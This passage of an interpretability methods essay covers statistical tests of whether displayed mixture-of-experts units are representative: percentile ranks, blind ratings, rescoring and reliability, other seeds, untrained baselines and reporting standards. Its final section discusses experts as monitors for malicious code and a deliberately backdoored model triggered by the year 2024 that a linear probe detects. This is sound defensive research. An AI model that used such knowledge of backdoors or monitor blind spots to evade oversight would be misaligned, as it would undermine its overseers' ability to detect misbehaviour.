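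Researchers who sample in clusters rarely know the correlation in advance. Instead of estimating it, they can use a cluster bootstrap, in which they repeatedly draw whole clusters from their data, with replacement, and recalculate the result. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) combines this with the correction for scorer error to estimate how often different reviewers of a scientific paper make similar points. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of points were similar, with a sensitivity of 61/70 and a specificity of 91/94 on a calibration set. Each of the 10,000 rounds draws 82 papers with replacement, draws new values for the sensitivity and specificity to reflect the size of the calibration set, and applies the correction. The middle 95 per cent of the results form the interval.

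For experts, the bootstrap would resample whole layers or whole Monet parts instead of papers. Three layers are too few clusters to give a reliable interval, so researchers would do better to score fewer experts per layer and cover more layers.

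## Testing whether the strongest examples are representative

Researchers can estimate the distribution of scores over all of a model's experts by scoring a random sample. They can then check where their published examples fall in that distribution. The examples are representative if they are spread throughout it, but if they all fall at the top, they show only what the best experts are like. If most of the model's experts are polysemantic, most experts in a representative set of examples will be too.

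Two invented models with 1,000 experts each illustrate the tests below. Each expert e has a score m(e), and each model's scores roughly follow a bell curve. Clean experts are common in model C, where the scores average 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.04, and rare in model R, where they average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.20. A paper on each model displays eight experts. By coincidence, both papers show the same eight scores, which average 0.90, so a reader who sees only the displayed experts cannot tell the models apart.

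### Percentile rank

The simplest test is to score all the experts, or a random sample, with the same procedure used for the displayed ones, then sort the scores.

| Score of the displayed expert | Rank in model C | Rank in model R |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 106 | 12 |
| 0.93 | 227 | 16 |
| 0.92 | 309 | 18 |
| 0.90 | 500 | 23 |
| 0.89 | 599 | 26 |
| 0.88 | 691 | 29 |
| 0.87 | 773 | 32 |
| 0.86 | 841 | 36 |

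A randomly drawn expert has a 5 per cent chance of ranking in the top 5 per cent, so the probability that eight random experts all do is 0.05^8, or about 4 × 10^-11. All eight experts from model R rank in the top 5 per cent, so they are almost certainly not a random draw. In model C, the average rank is 506, almost exactly what we would expect from a random draw.

Readers usually know that somebody chose the displayed experts, so the ranks are more useful than the tiny probability. In model R, the lowest-scoring displayed expert scores higher than 96 per cent of the experts.

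Eight experts are too few to reveal mild selection. The average rank of eight random experts falls between about 300 and 700 in 95 per cent of draws. If researchers avoided the worst fifth of the experts but otherwise chose at random, they would get an average rank of about 400, which is well within that range.

An expert's rank also depends on which score is used. According to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, a neuron's explanation can score very well on a common measure, the correlation between predicted and real activity on a mix of top-activating and random texts, and still have a fairly low F1. The role-playing-game expert that Herbst and colleagues present as remarkably specialised has a label score of 0.82. Most of the experts they labelled scored above 0.8, so this one is probably far from the top by that measure.

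### Blind ratings

Human raters can check whether the gap between displayed and ordinary experts is real or comes from the automatic scorer. The researchers print the same number of texts for each of the eight displayed experts and for, say, 40 random ones. They remove the labels, shuffle the sheets, and ask people who haven't read the paper to rate from 0 to 10 how well one concept explains each expert's texts. They then report each group's average rating and the gap between the two.

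If the marks follow the scores, the displayed and random experts both average 9.0 in model C, so the gap is zero. In model R, the displayed experts average 9.0 and the random ones 5.0, a gap of 4.0. Sampling 40 random experts adds a margin of error of about 0.6 points to that gap, so the two models are easy to tell apart.

A gap of zero can also mean that the raters give everything high marks. In the BERT experiment described earlier, annotators sometimes found patterns in random sentences. The shuffled pile should therefore include sheets of random tokens. If those sheets average 7, a mark of 9 is much less impressive. Blinding can also fail, because a rater who has seen the "US states" expert in a talk will recognise it.

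Cost is less of an obstacle than it used to be. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) uses crowdsourced raters to compare five methods for explaining neurons in image networks. It cut the labelling cost about 30-fold through importance sampling, showing raters the most informative inputs more often and weighting their answers to correct for that. Together with the study's other techniques, this reduced its cost from an estimated $108,000 to $720.

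### Rescoring on new text

An expert can score high because it is monosemantic or because the texts happened to suit it. Experts chosen for their high scores tend to score lower on new texts, because that luck doesn't carry over. This is regression to the mean.

Suppose that scores in model R vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.10 from one draw of texts to the next. An expert that scored 0.90 might have a true score of 0.90, or it might have a true score of 0.80 and have scored higher by chance. About three times as many experts have a true score near 0.80 as near 0.90, so there are more candidates for the second case.

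The size of the expected fall depends on the reliability r, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between experts. Here the total variance is 0.20² = 0.04 and chance accounts for 0.10² = 0.01 of it, so r = 0.03 / 0.04 = 0.75. If a is the average score of all experts, then

expected new score = a + r × (old score − a)

For the eight displayed experts in model R, the formula gives 0.50 + 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.80. In model C, the displayed experts have the average score, so the formula gives 0.90 again for any r.

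If the scores of the experts in model R fell to 0.80, that would mean these experts are exceptional, though less so than they first looked. A fall to 0.50 would mean they are ordinary experts that had scored high by chance. The researchers also need to rescore a random sample of experts, because if the new texts are harder, every expert's score will drop.

Measurements of r exist for sparse autoencoder features, and they are very low. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) redrew the texts used to label and score about 250 features in each of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. For detection scores, the kind most similar to the label scores for experts, r was 0.18 in Pythia and 0.07 in Apertus. The table shows how such values would affect the display from model R.

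| Reliability r | Expected average of the eight on new text |
|---|---|
| 1 (no chance variation) | 0.90 |
| 0.75 (the invented example) | 0.80 |
| 0.18 (detection, Pythia-160M) | 0.57 |
| 0.07 (detection, Apertus-8B) | 0.53 |

Van der Ben and colleagues tested four scores. With three of them, the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as little as two random lists of ten from 250 features, which share 0.4 features on average. The average score over all features varied much less between draws. The same data could therefore give a decent estimate of how good the features are overall while being nearly useless for picking the best ones.

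The low values may not apply to experts. Reliability depends on how much the units truly differ as well as on noise, so features of similar quality will have a low r even if the scoring is fairly precise. Anyone who displays experts should measure r on those experts. Comparing the labels from two draws can't replace this measurement, because in the same study the explanations stayed similar in wording even when the scores changed a lot.

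Rescoring experts on new text can mislead if that text is too similar to the original or too different from it. Seven of the nine tokens in Monet's "Expertise" list probably come from one web page, so the label would look stable on a second corpus that contained copies of that page. An expert for Finnish, however, would score badly on an English corpus without being any less monosemantic. Van der Ben and colleagues make this point about their own results for different corpora, but their rankings also changed between two collections of general web text, where specialisation by domain is an unlikely explanation.

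### The whole activity range

Researchers could run all the tests so far on only an expert's top texts. To test weaker examples too, they can sample tokens from a displayed expert's whole activity range, as for the label score proposed earlier. They take the same number of tokens from each of several equal-sized bands. Raters then judge whether each token fits the published label, without knowing which band it came from.

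*DECODE* (2026), a study of why automatic labelling fails, uses a sampling scheme of this kind for autoencoder features. It divides a feature's examples into four bands by strength of activation and takes five from each. Five tokens per band are enough to describe an expert, but too few to measure how often a label fits. A label that fits 55 per cent of a band will fit all five sampled tokens one time in 20. Pooling eight displayed experts gives a more useful sample of 40 tokens per band.

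Suppose an expert with the label "dates" gives these results:

| Band | Tokens that fit "dates" | Share of the expert's total output |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest quarter | 95% | 60% |
| Second quarter | 80% | 25% |
| Third quarter | 40% | 10% |
| Weakest quarter | 15% | 5% |

The label fits 58 per cent of the tokens, but those tokens account for 82 per cent of the expert's output. The first figure is relevant to inferring from the expert's activity that the text contains a date, while the second is more relevant to understanding what the expert contributes. From a top-ten list, a reader would estimate both figures at close to 95 per cent.

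Some decline towards the weaker bands is normal. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that explanations score significantly lower on random text fragments than on a mix of top and random fragments, although the features still beat the baselines. Researchers should therefore run the same procedure on a few random experts. If the displayed experts decline more steeply than the random ones, they lose some or all of their advantage at lower activity.

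The test fails if the bands come from already filtered texts. For example, dividing the 40 top texts in Herbst and colleagues' procedure into quarters would produce four bands that are all from the extreme top of the range.

### Another seed and an untrained model

A display can be representative of one trained network but not of others with the same design. Training starts from random parameters set by a number called the seed, and a different seed may lead to different experts. The toy networks described earlier varied in this way between runs.

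To check, researchers train the model again from another seed and repeat the search for good experts with the same rule and the same effort. Three results are possible:

- The search finds experts for the same concepts. The display then describes something that the design and the data reliably produce.
- It finds equally clean experts for other concepts. The "US states" expert was then an accident of one run, but the quality of the display was not.
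- It finds nothing comparable, and the display describes one fortunate network.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, has a general formula for this kind of agreement. If F_i is the set of units found with seed i, and there are K seeds, then

stability = (1 / K(K − 1)) Σ Align(F_i, F_j)

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different seeds and Align is any measure of how similar two sets are. For a display of eight experts, Align could be the share of the eight concepts for which the other network also has an expert. Expert numbers are arbitrary, so the match has to be by concept or by the tokens the experts process.

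To test a sparse autoencoder with a new seed, researchers only have to retrain the autoencoder, and van der Ben and colleagues cite evidence that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features from one seed to the next. Experts are part of the model, so a new seed means training a new language model. That is feasible for small research models but not for most outsiders who study large ones. The rule for matching experts between networks can also be too strict. If dates go to one expert in the first network and to two in the second, they will fail a one-to-one match even if all three experts are fully monosemantic.

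The untrained model takes much less compute because it needs no training. Researchers take the same architecture with its initial random parameters and search it as thoroughly as the trained model. If they find eight experts that raters score as highly as the published ones, the published examples are no evidence that training produced clean experts. If they find none, the clean experts are a result of training.

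The gap between trained and untrained models depends on the score used. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, compares autoencoders for a trained language model with autoencoders for a randomly initialised one. Those for the trained model scored only slightly higher on automatic labels but far higher on sparse probing. Heap and colleagues, whose randomised networks produced similar label scores, recommend including such baselines routinely and measuring how abstract each feature is. For experts, one could count the different words among the tokens that fit the label, since an untrained expert might handle only a single word.

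### Displays that avoid the problem

Researchers can also choose displays that need less checking. *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* contains examples of nearly every kind, with captions that state how they were chosen.

For two image classifiers, one with 256 experts and one with 32, Oldfield and colleagues show the first few experts in numerical order. For each expert, they draw images at random from all those on which it has a weight of at least 0.5. In the 32-expert layer, the first expert handles alligators, limousines and a quilt, while many experts in the 256-expert layer handle a single class or a broader category. The display still omits images on which an expert has a weight below 0.5, and a longer version in the appendix skips experts that never reach that weight.

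Oldfield and colleagues show four manually selected experts from their GPT-2 model in the main text, including expert 8 in layer 5, which is most active on compound adjectives. The appendix shows the first 12 experts in that layer, unfiltered, so readers can compare expert 8 with 11 others. The researchers point out a token in the list for expert 2 that is unrelated to the rest, and describe it as a sign of polysemanticity.

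Choosing experts in numerical order is fair only if the numbering is arbitrary. In Monet, experts (1, 1) to (1, 8) all have the same first part, so the first eight would be closely related. Choosing experts at random with a published seed avoids this.

Researchers who want to keep their showcase experts can print an equal number of random experts beside them, in the same format. Showing the worst experts beside the best can also help explain low scores. Herbst and colleagues publish five low-scoring experts with texts and a diagnosis for each, which let readers see that several had bad labels and not necessarily mixed functions. The scores alone could not have shown this. The lowest scores in a large set are also subject to regression to the mean, since they are partly bad luck and should rise on new text.

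An even better display would show experts at fixed percentiles. In the two invented models, it would contain these scores:

| Position among all experts | Model C | Model R |
|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| 75th | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| 50th | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 25th | 0.87 | 0.37 |
| 5th | 0.83 | 0.17 |

With only five experts per model, a reader can see the difference that the two showcase displays hid completely.

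If none of this suits the purpose of a figure, it still helps to state how the examples were selected, as in "We read the lists of 400 random experts and show the eight that best separate the meanings of an ambiguous word." Readers need to know how large the search was to judge how much evidence eight good examples provide.

### Reporting standards

Interpretability has no settled reporting standard that covers how examples are chosen. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists cherry-picking among the field's problems and says that papers may omit negative results, failure cases and coverage statistics. It proposes evaluating methods on five dimensions: whether a method credits the right components, how much of a behaviour they explain, how stable the findings are, whether the components cause the behaviour, and whether people can use the explanation. These are sensible, but a paper could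 do well on all five with a few hand-picked experts. Its "coverage" is the share of inputs on which the chosen components have an effect, not the share of components that are interpretable.

Van der Ben and colleagues give a more concrete checklist with five entries: the corpus, the number of examples and how the researchers selected them, the number of independent draws, the name and version of the model that writes the explanations, and at least one measure of stability. They also suggest caution with scores whose reliability is below 0.5, and with any list of top features whose overlap with a second list is less than twice what chance would predict.

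Herbst and colleagues describe their corpus, sampling and explainer model in enough detail to satisfy three of the entries, but they describe only one draw. *Position* (2026), which audits ten interpretability papers, also calls for papers to state the assumptions on which their causal claims depend. For experts, these would include the assumption that later layers do not cancel what an expert adds.

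A paper that displays experts should also report four things, which would all fit in a caption: the number of experts in the population, the number inspected, the rule for choosing among them, and the percentile rank of each one displayed.

### When one rare expert is enough

For some uses, it may not matter whether typical experts are monosemantic. Someone who wants to monitor a model for one dangerous behaviour needs only one expert that reliably signals it, even if the other 999 are polysemantic. Oldfield and colleagues take a similar view of idle experts in their own models. They would rather have too many experts than too few, so long as some individual experts perform the computations of interest.

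I think this is right about monitoring. To judge a monitor, we need to know its error rate for the behaviour it is meant to detect. Suppose a model writes malicious code in one text in 10,000, and an expert is active on 95 per cent of those texts and on 0.1 per cent of all others. In a million texts, the expert will flag 95 of the 100 malicious ones and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 9 per cent of its alarms will be correct. Whether that is good enough depends on how much work it takes to check an alarm, not on how common monosemantic experts are.

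But the other tests still apply to rare experts. A researcher who searches 1,000 experts for the best monitor will pick one whose result was partly luck, and its error rate will be worse on new text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave when a prompt gave the year as 2024. A simple linear probe on the model's internal values distinguished the triggered texts from the others almost perfectly, scoring above 99 per cent on a measure where guessing gives 50, without anyone having to find a monosemantic unit. An expert is worth using as a monitor only if it does better than such a probe or is easier to understand.

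Which evidence a claim needs depends on how far it reaches:

| Claim | Does it need prevalence? | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| This design can produce a clean expert | No | One example that holds up on new text and across its activity range |
| This expert can monitor behaviour X | No | Error rates for X on realistic new text |
| Most behaviours on a list have a clean expert | No | A list fixed in advance, and a search for each behaviour |
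| Experts in this model are monosemantic | Yes | Scores for a random sample of experts |
| Expert labels explain most of what the model does | Yes, weighted by usage | The same, plus tests of what the experts contribute |
| Model A has cleaner experts than model B | Yes | The same procedure applied to random samples from both |

People who treat an active expert as a sign that the model is probably writing malicious code also tend to treat an inactive one as a sign that it isn't. The first inference depends only on that expert, but the second depends on all the others too, because a polysemantic one might handle cases that the monitor misses. Measuring how often this happens requires testing the whole model on many kinds of malicious code, including kinds not used to choose the expert.
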